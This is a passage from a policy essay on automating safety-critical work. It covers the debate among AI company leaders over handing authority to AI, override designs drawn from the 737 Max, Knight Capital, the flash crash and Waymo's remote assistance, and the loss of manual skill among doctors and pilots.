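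Displaced workers are entitled to help even when the safety case for removing them is sound, because everyone else gains from a change that costs them their income. Wien's managers offered to buy a smaller airline, where third crew members on the 737 could have become captains. The pilots turned the offer down, but the two sides had at least bargained over the job losses, which the presidential inquiry had not been told to consider. A government could use part of the savings to fund retraining or early retirement, and announce this in the same decision that ends the job.

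Appeals and review dates matter because the first decision may be wrong or become outdated. An appeal lets one person challenge a result, while a review is a chance to check whether the whole arrangement still works. Union contracts were useful here because they expired. An arbitration panel required three people in United's 737s only until the next contract ended, after which the parties had to consider the matter again. By contrast, the presidential task force dissolved 60 days after delivering its report. A public decision could set a date for the same body, or its successor, to compare the promised results with the actual ones.

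This takes time, and people can die because of the delay if the machine is better. The burden should therefore grow with the stakes and with how hard the change is to undo. A country that wants to ban driving needs more than ten days of hearings, while a hospital that wants software to sort its appointment letters needs fewer.

### Completing a task or governing

In November 2026 leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how far such handovers should go. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of the idea use self-driving cars as an example, arguing that once statistics show machines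 drive more safely, people should drive far less or not at all.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for giving AI control of "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

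Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes him as putting "legitimacy or self-determination" ahead of efficiency and security. He opposed letting AI govern society, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its reporting.

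The two camps disagree less than they appear to. All of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without a person, and none of their leaders publicly proposes letting AI replace elected government. Amodei's distinction is useful, but some cases are hard to place on either side.

Automating a task can also involve making policy. Setting the cut-off for software that reads mammograms means choosing how many missed cancers the public should accept. Software that drives one car to the station makes no such choice, but software that directed every car in a city would decide whose streets get the traffic. A single decision on a benefit claim applies a rule that a legislature wrote. If software makes a million such decisions and nobody can examine them, its interpretation of the rule replaces what the legislature wrote.

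The line therefore depends less on the kind of work than on who sets the goal and the acceptable trade-offs, and whether the people affected can change them. A possible future economy that Amodei described in a 2024 essay falls on the governing side. In it, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He added that those judgements could derive from human values. Even then, people would still need a way to overrule them.

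Writing software can fall on either side. Amodei lists it among the tasks that AI might do from start to finish, yet he wants limits on AI that builds its own successors without proper human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September. A program that sorts invoices affects one office, whereas code that trains the next model can influence what later systems do everywhere.

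Deciding to end human control is an act of government, even for a job as narrow as reading a scan. A machine can provide evidence about its own error rate, but people who answer to the public should decide whether that rate is acceptable and when to review it.

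## Should people keep the power to override?

A public decision to let a machine work alone does not settle whether anyone can interrupt it. "Override" can mean three different powers, and each requires something very different from the person who holds it.

| Power | What the person must know | Time available | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | That something is wrong | Often seconds or less | Little, if stopping is safe |
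| Refuse one decision | Why this decision is wrong | As long as the decision can wait | Judgement about that kind of case |
| Take over the task | Everything the machine was dealing with | None to spare, since the task continues | The whole job |

A lift passenger who presses the red button stops the lift without knowing how to run it. A doctor who rejects the software's diagnosis refuses one decision. A pilot who switches off the autopilot in a storm takes over and has to fly the aircraft.

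### A system the pilots had not heard of

The crews of the two Boeing 737 Max aircraft that crashed had some form of all three powers. The Max's engines were larger and further forward than those of older 737s, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

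On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain could reverse each push with a thumb switch, but five seconds after he released it the software could start again. He countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

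Two other switches would have stopped MCAS completely by cutting power to the electric motor in the tail. The evening before, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and reached Jakarta safely. Their written report didn't mention the switches. The next day's crew, who didn't know MCAS existed, kept countering its commands one at a time when they needed to shut it off.

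Boeing then reminded airlines about the switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same fault used them, so the pilots had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The crew had been able to stop MCAS, but that was of little use because they could not then control the tail themselves.

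According to Boeing's own records, a typical pilot would react to an MCAS fault in about four seconds, and a delay of more than ten could be catastrophic. The revised software compares two sensors and acts only once each time it detects a high angle of attack. It also can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up, so a pilot can now overpower it without first diagnosing the fault.

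### A machine that overrides the pilot

American F-16 fighters have a system that overrides the pilot. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, in service since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. When only about a second and a half remains to avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at the student to recover. The student's aircraft had an automatic recovery system, which pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness. By the early 2020s the system had saved around a dozen pilots, although counting each case as a save means judging that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone.

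The machine carries out the manoeuvre unless the pilot cancels it with a switch on the control stick. If it needed the pilot's consent, it would fail when the pilot is unconscious, which is when it is most useful.

The engineers also made it act very late, because they expected pilots to turn off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying. By the time it intervenes, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so it seldom conflicts with what the pilot is doing. MCAS, by contrast, acted repeatedly on a false reading while the pilots were alert and trying to climb.

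### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, could have stopped its software at any moment on 1 August 2012. It had installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. As Feldman recounts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the code to one of the firm's servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old program that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out, but no longer tracked whether it had bought or sold enough.

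The SEC's order against the firm allows a reconstruction of the morning:

1. At 8:01 a.m. Knight's computers began sending staff automatic emails that named the faulty program. They sent 97 before trading opened, but the firm didn't treat such emails as alarms, and nobody acted.
2. At 9:30 the market opened. Customers' orders reached the bad server, which began trading without limit.
3. At the morning's average rate, Knight was adding about $150 million of unwanted shares and short positions every minute. It would have passed $1 billion before 9:37.
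4. While trading continued, staff tried to repair the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then ran the old program too, which made the problem worse.
5. At about 10:15 Knight finally stopped the orders. From 212 small customer orders, the router had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of delay.

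Knight's staff tried to understand the fault before stopping the system. That is reasonable when people are rejecting a single decision, but to stop a machine they only need to know that something is badly wrong. Knight had no clear procedure for shutting the system down first and investigating afterwards.

Even a quick person would have been too slow to prevent a large loss. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate the trades were accumulating, an automatic block would have acted within a second.

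In the United States, the SEC's market access rule already required such a block. Brokers must have controls that reject erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale says one lesson is to have a control that halts a system when it behaves abnormally.

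Since 2018, European rules have also required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders. Compliance staff must be able to use it or have constant contact with somebody who can, so the decision doesn't rest only with the engineers who built the system. But a kill switch can't undo completed trades. If Knight had pressed one at 9:31, it would still have had roughly $150 million of positions to unwind.

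### The five-second pause

An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a fund manager used an algorithm to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold faster when other people traded more.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Buyers were disappearing, and orders to buy the main fund that tracks the same index fell to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds because it detected that the next trades could push the price outside a set range. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the algorithm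 kept selling until 2:51.

During the pause, nobody could trade at a lower price and trigger more automatic selling, but traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing back buyers and leading to the rally. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. Still, prices began to recover immediately after the pause, while the large seller was still active, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

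Other automatic stops that day did harm. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves. These pauses protected each firm, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares sold for a penny. An exchange-wide pause avoids this because it stops sellers as well as buyers.

Pauses can also spread confusion if they affect only part of a market. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Pauses may also be too short. Regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause in 2010 had worked but might not be enough after a major piece of news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

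A machine usually triggers these stops because a person would barely have noticed the problem in five seconds. A person may also hesitate to halt a whole market for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. People still make the important decision, which is where to set the limit, and they can make it while the market is calm and they have time to debate it.

### Advice from a distance

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to stop it, so companies employ remote staff, whose powers vary widely. Waymo's staff can answer a question or suggest a path, but the car decides whether to accept. About 70 are on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and they respond when a car requests help rather than watching the cars continuously.

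In letters to Senator Edward Markey, the companies described other limits on how staff can control their vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives its staff no way to steer, brake or accelerate. Tesla lets staff take control as a last resort, once the car has nearly stopped, and caps the speed at 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

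The distinction between advice and control matters because signals are delayed in transit. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 250 milliseconds to its staff in the Philippines, and a car at 35 mph travels about four metres in that time. The delay would be dangerous if staff were steering, but it matters much less when they are answering a question while the car monitors the road.

Advice can still cause a bad decision. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators. Nobody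 was hurt.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence contributed. The worker's location makes both less likely than a simple human mistake. The case also shows a limit to Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer to a question it couldn't settle itself.

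All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how many staff a fleet would need on a bad day.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, leaving cars waiting in the road.

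A modest surge is enough to cause this. Suppose 70 staff take 30 seconds over each request, so they can handle 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, there is little delay. At 160, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than eight minutes to reach the front. (Only the staff number is real.)

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves up to 64 cases where somebody had to fetch it. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to a fire, and a city bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes.

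Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The suspension stopped new trips but didn't clear the cars already stuck in the road. The agency admits that it can't fully separate the trouble caused by the cars from that caused by the power cut using its records.

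Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. The design also contributed, because asking for help is a sensible precaution for a single car but becomes a correlated failure when hundreds of cars ask at once. Similarly, one stopped car is a nuisance, but several can trap one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff who treat each car separately may then struggle to work out which to move first.

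Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so they need less confirmation, and says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March, its representatives wouldn't say how many extra staff it had hired, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports.

### California's new law

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a company must immediately send a "local incident technician" when one of its cars crashes and gets stuck, blocks traffic or needs help on the spot, or when emergency services ask for one. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car by hand or tow it. If a shared fault disables much of a fleet, the company must tell local emergency dispatchers where the cars are.

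The law also covers taxis without a steering wheel or pedals, such as Zoox's. A firefighter can't steer one of these from inside, so remote staff must be able to turn it off, move it as an emergency official directs, or put it in neutral for people to push. The state cannot let companies deploy cars that don't comply.

A city can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the duties on technicians and notification, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. If all 64 cars in San Francisco had qualified for the larger penalty, the total would have been $640,000. Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week nationally by February, so $640,000 would be 8 per cent of one week's fares, assuming $20 a trip. The threat of losing permission to operate is a much stronger incentive than these penalties.

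An early version of the bill required one remote worker for every three cars and a technician on the scene within ten minutes. The Reason Foundation, in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, objected that the ratio didn't account for how often cars need help, and that the deadline didn't account for distance and traffic. Under the ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 remote workers on duty instead of 70. The final law drops both figures and leaves response times to guidelines from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

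That is more sensible than a fixed ratio, but it leaves two gaps. A company must have enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions its own planning identifies, so a company that underestimates a disaster can still comply. Its duty to respond to every call for remote help also lapses when the wider phone network fails. A major earthquake could both exceed the planned capacity and knock out the phone network, and then only technicians already nearby could help.

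### Designing an override

These cases suggest who should hold each power. Anyone close to the danger, including a passenger or a firefighter, should be able to stop a machine if stopping is safe. Fewer people should be able to take over, because that requires training and a full understanding of the situation. Somebody outside the team that runs the machine should also be able to stop it, since that team may be busy trying to save the system, as Knight's engineers were.

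A person can hold an override only if they have time to use it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm.

The ground-collision system has about a second and a half to act, and Knight passed its limit in less than a second, so a machine has to trigger the stop in both cases. When an ambulance is blocked, there are minutes to act, which is enough for a person who can reach the company by phone. Since July 2026 California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Designers should measure how long ordinary users take to react under stress instead of assuming a prompt reaction, as Boeing did.

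Engineers also need to plan the safe state that a machine enters after a stop. A lift can wait between floors, but a car in a junction needs to move to the kerb. An aircraft in flight can't stand still, so the closest substitute may be another automatic system. Some small aircraft now have a button that a passenger can press if the pilot collapses, and the aircraft then chooses an airport and lands itself. Engineers should check that the safe state still works if every machine in the fleet enters it at once.

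Every use of an override should leave a record of who used it, what the machine was about to do and what happened next. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions each week. A good log would also include occasions when somebody should have intervened and didn't. Reviewers should treat honest false alarms leniently, or people will hesitate when they need to intervene. Repeated misuse is a reason to retrain a person or limit their power to override.

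Finally, an override needs regular drills, because it may go unused for years. If a company tests its kill switch once a month for five years without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, by the rule of three. Drills should include hard cases, such as a full fleet, a dead phone network or the absence of the only trained employee. San Francisco has asked for exercises with the companies, including some on the road.

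### Worse decisions and open doors

The main objection to overrides is that people use them badly. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it did, and a pilot who disobeys a collision-avoidance command can cause an accident like the one over Überlingen. A pilot can also crash a plane on purpose, as the first officer of a Germanwings airliner did in 2015 when he locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic system could have prevented that crash only if the first officer had been unable to switch it off.

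This is a strong argument against letting people refuse individual decisions when a machine is demonstrably better, but a weaker one against letting them stop the machine. If a needless stop costs $50 in delay and a justified one prevents $500,000 of harm, a stop button is worth having even if people press it needlessly 9,999 times for every time they are right. On a motorway, however, a needless stop could cause a crash, so the button should make the car pull off the road before it stops.

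Attackers can also exploit overrides. Aurora argues that because its trucks accept no remote steering or braking, neither its own staff nor outsiders can drive them from a distance. That is an advantage over Tesla's arrangement, although Tesla reduces the risk with encryption, checks on who is connecting and a speed cap. A criminal who took over a thousand cars could do far less harm at 10 mph than at full speed.

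Companies can therefore keep the power to stop cars without the power to take over. But people can also misuse a stop. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and a hacker who triggered a fleet-wide stop could deliberately recreate the December gridlock. It would be safer to let one person stop one car but require two people in separate places to stop a whole fleet, provided drills show they can do it fast enough.

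For cars, the best compromise is to let people stop the vehicle and then move it only at walking pace, preferably while standing beside it. That would have freed the ambulance in San Francisco without letting anyone drive a taxi across the city remotely. A compromise is harder to find for aircraft and surgery, because stopping halfway can kill. Until a second machine can finish the job safely, a person must be able to take over, and that power is of little use unless they can still do the work by hand.

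## What is lost when nobody can do the job by hand?

The ability to do a job by hand usually disappears in stages. Once a machine does most of the work, people practise less. Employers then need to train fewer newcomers, and after some years they run short of teachers. Eventually they stop maintaining the old equipment. A pilot who is out of practice may only need some hours of flying, but a country that has stopped training pilots has to rebuild the profession with whoever still remembers how to fly.

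Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists with 30-year careers, so about 33 retire and 33 qualify each year. If it stops training them, 500 are left after 15 years. If it then restarts training, which takes five years, another 167 retire before the first newcomers qualify, leaving 333. To get back to 1,000 over the following ten years, it would have to train 100 a year, three times the old intake, with a third as many specialists to teach them. The trainees would also need cases to practise on, and the machine would be handling most of those.

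There is some evidence of the early stages of this loss. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. Without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those who used an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz about the task afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors. The engineers' problem is harder to put right than the accountants', because they had not learned the skill in the first place.

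### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics for about three months before and three months after the clinics introduced such software. In the second period, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

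Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, that rate was 22.4 per cent on days without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with the software it was 25.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from the original rate. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the number found per patient hardly changed.

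The software may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. One clinic, which began with an unusually high rate of 39.7 per cent, also accounts for much of the fall. Without it, the rate drops from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, which could be due to chance, although leaving out the clinic with the largest fall biases the comparison in the software's favour.

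Two other studies found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of patients before using the software and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not clearly different from their starting rate. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital, but the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

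These results conflict less than they seem to. The interval for experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent. The software had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Polish doctors were still using software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software.

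Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. If the Polish effect is real, the doctors more likely became less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. Attention can presumably recover faster than skill, but patients examined during an unexpected outage would still get a worse inspection. Reduced attention would also mean that some trials overstate the software's benefit, because doctors who switch between aided and unaided work do worse than usual when unaided.

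### What airline pilots forget

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Although the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, the aircraft hit the Atlantic within four and a half minutes of the autopilot disconnecting, killing all 228 people on board.

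French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. So lost skill only partly explains the crash. Because the autopilot normally did the flying at that altitude, the airline had never taught the co-pilots to do it by hand in an emergency.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with blocked sensors that made every airspeed display wrong. Fifteen flew on until the stall warning went off. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust, and half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

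The same pilots were still fairly good at controlling the aircraft by hand, even though only two sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer switched off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and climb away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. None had kept up their practice with beacons.

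A 1971 experiment found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months, so inactivity seems to affect thinking more than handling. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of their own pilots to compare against, so some of the errors they recorded may have nothing to do with automation. They also told the co-pilot not to offer advice, which made the task harder than it would be on a real flight.

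Handling skills also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Pilots may not notice the decline. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reported that 30 airline pilots rated their instrument flying highly but performed all five test manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence.

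The FAA has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, and EASA recommends assessing the risks first. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which covers a survey of just over 20 airlines, reports that some airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying with passengers on board. Pilots also worry that a slightly untidy approach will show up in the airline's flight data and get them into trouble. The least experienced pilots practise hand flying the least.

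An airline could cheaply remove one of these obstacles by recording planned practice separately and treating small deviations during it as training data. Simulators help with failures too dangerous to rehearse in the air, but a pilot in a simulator usually expects something to go wrong.

### When machines learn from machines

Doctors who forget how to diagnose a disease also can't tell when a machine misdiagnoses it. Froomkin and colleagues use the term "diagnostic monoculture" for a medical specialty that has standardised on one mechanised approach to diagnosis, and they worry about what later machines would learn from such a specialty.

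Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and software mistakes it for something milder in 50 of them. If doctors also diagnose these patients independently, the two sets of records will differ and somebody can investigate. If the software makes the only diagnosis, the records show 950 patients with the disease, and the software appears to have found them all. A new version trained on those records would learn the same mistake.

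If a machine misdiagnoses patients, their failure to recover might reveal the error. But if a second machine chooses treatments from the first machine's diagnoses, everyone with the same symptoms may get the same drug, and nobody will have data on whether another drug would have worked better. The specialty also has fewer experts who might suspect that something is wrong, and fewer places to train new ones.

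A fault in a medical model can go unnoticed for a long time even with doctors present. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors couldn't judge the model's overall accuracy because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The researchers measured it by using separate criteria to decide who had sepsis.

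Keeping doctors on staff is therefore not enough to prevent a monoculture. Somebody also has to check the machine's answers against answers it did not produce. In breast screening, a biopsy can provide that check, and a missed cancer often becomes apparent later. The danger is greater in fields such as psychiatry, where the diagnosis often rests on judgement and no later test can settle it.

### Beacons, stars and an empty trading floor

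Some organisations keep an old method in reserve. American aircraft now navigate mainly by satellite, but satellite signals are weak and easy to jam. In 2016 the FAA decided to shut down about 300 of its nearly 900 ground radio beacons and keep the rest as a minimum backup network. If an aircraft at least 5,000 feet above the ground loses its satellite signal, the beacons should let it reach an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land without satellites.

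This design is economical because the FAA worked out what a stranded aircraft needs and paid only for that. However, the 747 pilots had a lot of trouble with the same kind of beacons. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it, but most of their mistakes came later, when they had to keep track of their position and decide what to do next. Even if the government maintains every transmitter, the reserve could still be weak if crews don't practise.

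By the mid-2000s the US Navy had stopped teaching officers to find their position from the sun and stars, since satellites were far more accurate. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Reviving the skill was relatively easy because international rules still required merchant officers to learn it, so teachers, textbooks and sextants remained available. Under a clear sky, a sextant gives a position to within a mile or two, which is good enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour.

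The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Trading became fully electronic, and the market kept working. The finance researchers Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch compared the exchange's shares with shares that already traded without a floor. They found that the closure widened spreads and made prices less accurate. They also studied what each group of returning traders added when the floor reopened in two stages that spring, and concluded that talking in person had given traders useful information that algorithms lacked.

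The closure came during some of the most turbulent weeks in the market's history, so other differences between the shares may have contributed to the result. It is still good evidence that floor traders slightly improved ordinary trading, but not that they are a useful reserve. If the computers failed, the few hundred people on the floor could not handle billions of shares a day by hand, and the exchange's real fallback is another set of computers.

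### What is a reserve worth?

A reserve for outages is worth its cost if

yearly cost < chance of an outage × its length × harm per day × share of the harm prevented.

Suppose a hospital group could pay $2 million a year to keep enough radiologists to read urgent scans without software. All the figures here are invented:

| Situation | Chance per year | Length | Harm per day | Share prevented | Expected benefit per year | Worth $2 million? |
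|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 10 days | $5 million | 60% | $3 million | Yes |
| Short outage | 10% | 1 day | $5 million | 60% | $0.3 million | No |
| Work that can wait | 10% | 10 days | $0.5 million | 60% | $0.3 million | No |
| Radiologists out of practice | 10% | 10 days | $5 million | 20% | $1 million | No |
| Rare but very long outage | 1% | 180 days | $5 million | 60% | $5.4 million | Yes |

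A ten-day delay matters little for most routine mammograms but could kill a patient with a bleeding brain, so the hospitals might keep the reserve only for emergency scans. The rarest outage in the table most justifies a reserve, but its likelihood is the hardest to estimate because nobody can learn the odds of a six-month failure from five years of records. Planners can instead calculate how likely such a failure would have to be to justify the cost of the reserve. In this example, a chance of one in 270 a year is enough.

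The formula leaves out what people may learn later. If closing a reserve can't be undone and better information is on the way, waiting has extra value, which economists call option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this argument for decisions about developing wild land, such as flooding a valley, which can't be reversed.

Suppose a health service could save $20 million a year for 20 years, $400 million in total, by closing its last training programme for radiologists. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the software has a hidden flaw that would do $1.5 billion of harm if no radiologists were left. Closing the programme now has an expected gain of 400 − 0.2 × 1,500 = $100 million, so it looks worthwhile.

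If three more years of monitoring would show whether the flaw exists, the service is better off waiting. It would give up $60 million of savings but close the programme only if the software is sound, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $340 million = $272 million. That is $172 million more than the expected gain from closing now.

That result depends on two conditions. First, the flaw must be reasonably likely, since below a probability of about 5 per cent it is better to close the programme at once. Second, the service must get an answer within the three years. If it learns nothing and closes the programme anyway, it has spent $60 million for no benefit, so waiting for more evidence is a poor choice when nobody is collecting any.

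### Ways to keep the ability

According to Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The main candidates preserve different things:

| Method | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory practice | The skill of people already trained | People may practise only the easy parts |
| A sample always done by people | Skill, and an independent check on the machine | It costs labour, and people may do the work worse |
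| A paid expert corps | Teachers, researchers and deep knowledge | Too few people to replace the machine in an outage |
| Drills | Procedures, equipment and staffing plans | Participants know the failure is coming |
| A second, independent machine | Capacity to do the work | It may share the first machine's flaws, and people still lose practice |

Having people handle a sample of cases is the best protection against a diagnostic monoculture, but it raises an ethical problem because, if the software is better, patients in the sample get worse care so that doctors can stay in practice. Hospitals can avoid this in scan reading by having the radiologist read the scan before seeing the software's result, then using both readings. The patient loses nothing, the radiologist gets real practice, and every disagreement is a chance to find an error. An operation can't be done twice, so surgeons have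 to rely more on simulators and on cases where people do about as well as the machine.

Practice also has to be concentrated in few enough people to keep them skilled. England's breast screening programme has long expected its readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while American rules require 960 over two years. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year with two readers per scan, which is enough work for 40 people at the English standard. If software clears 70 per cent of the scans, the rest is enough work for 12. The programme can keep 12 well-practised readers or 40 who each read 1,500 scans a year. The smaller group would be better at checking the software, but the larger one would be more useful if the software broke down.

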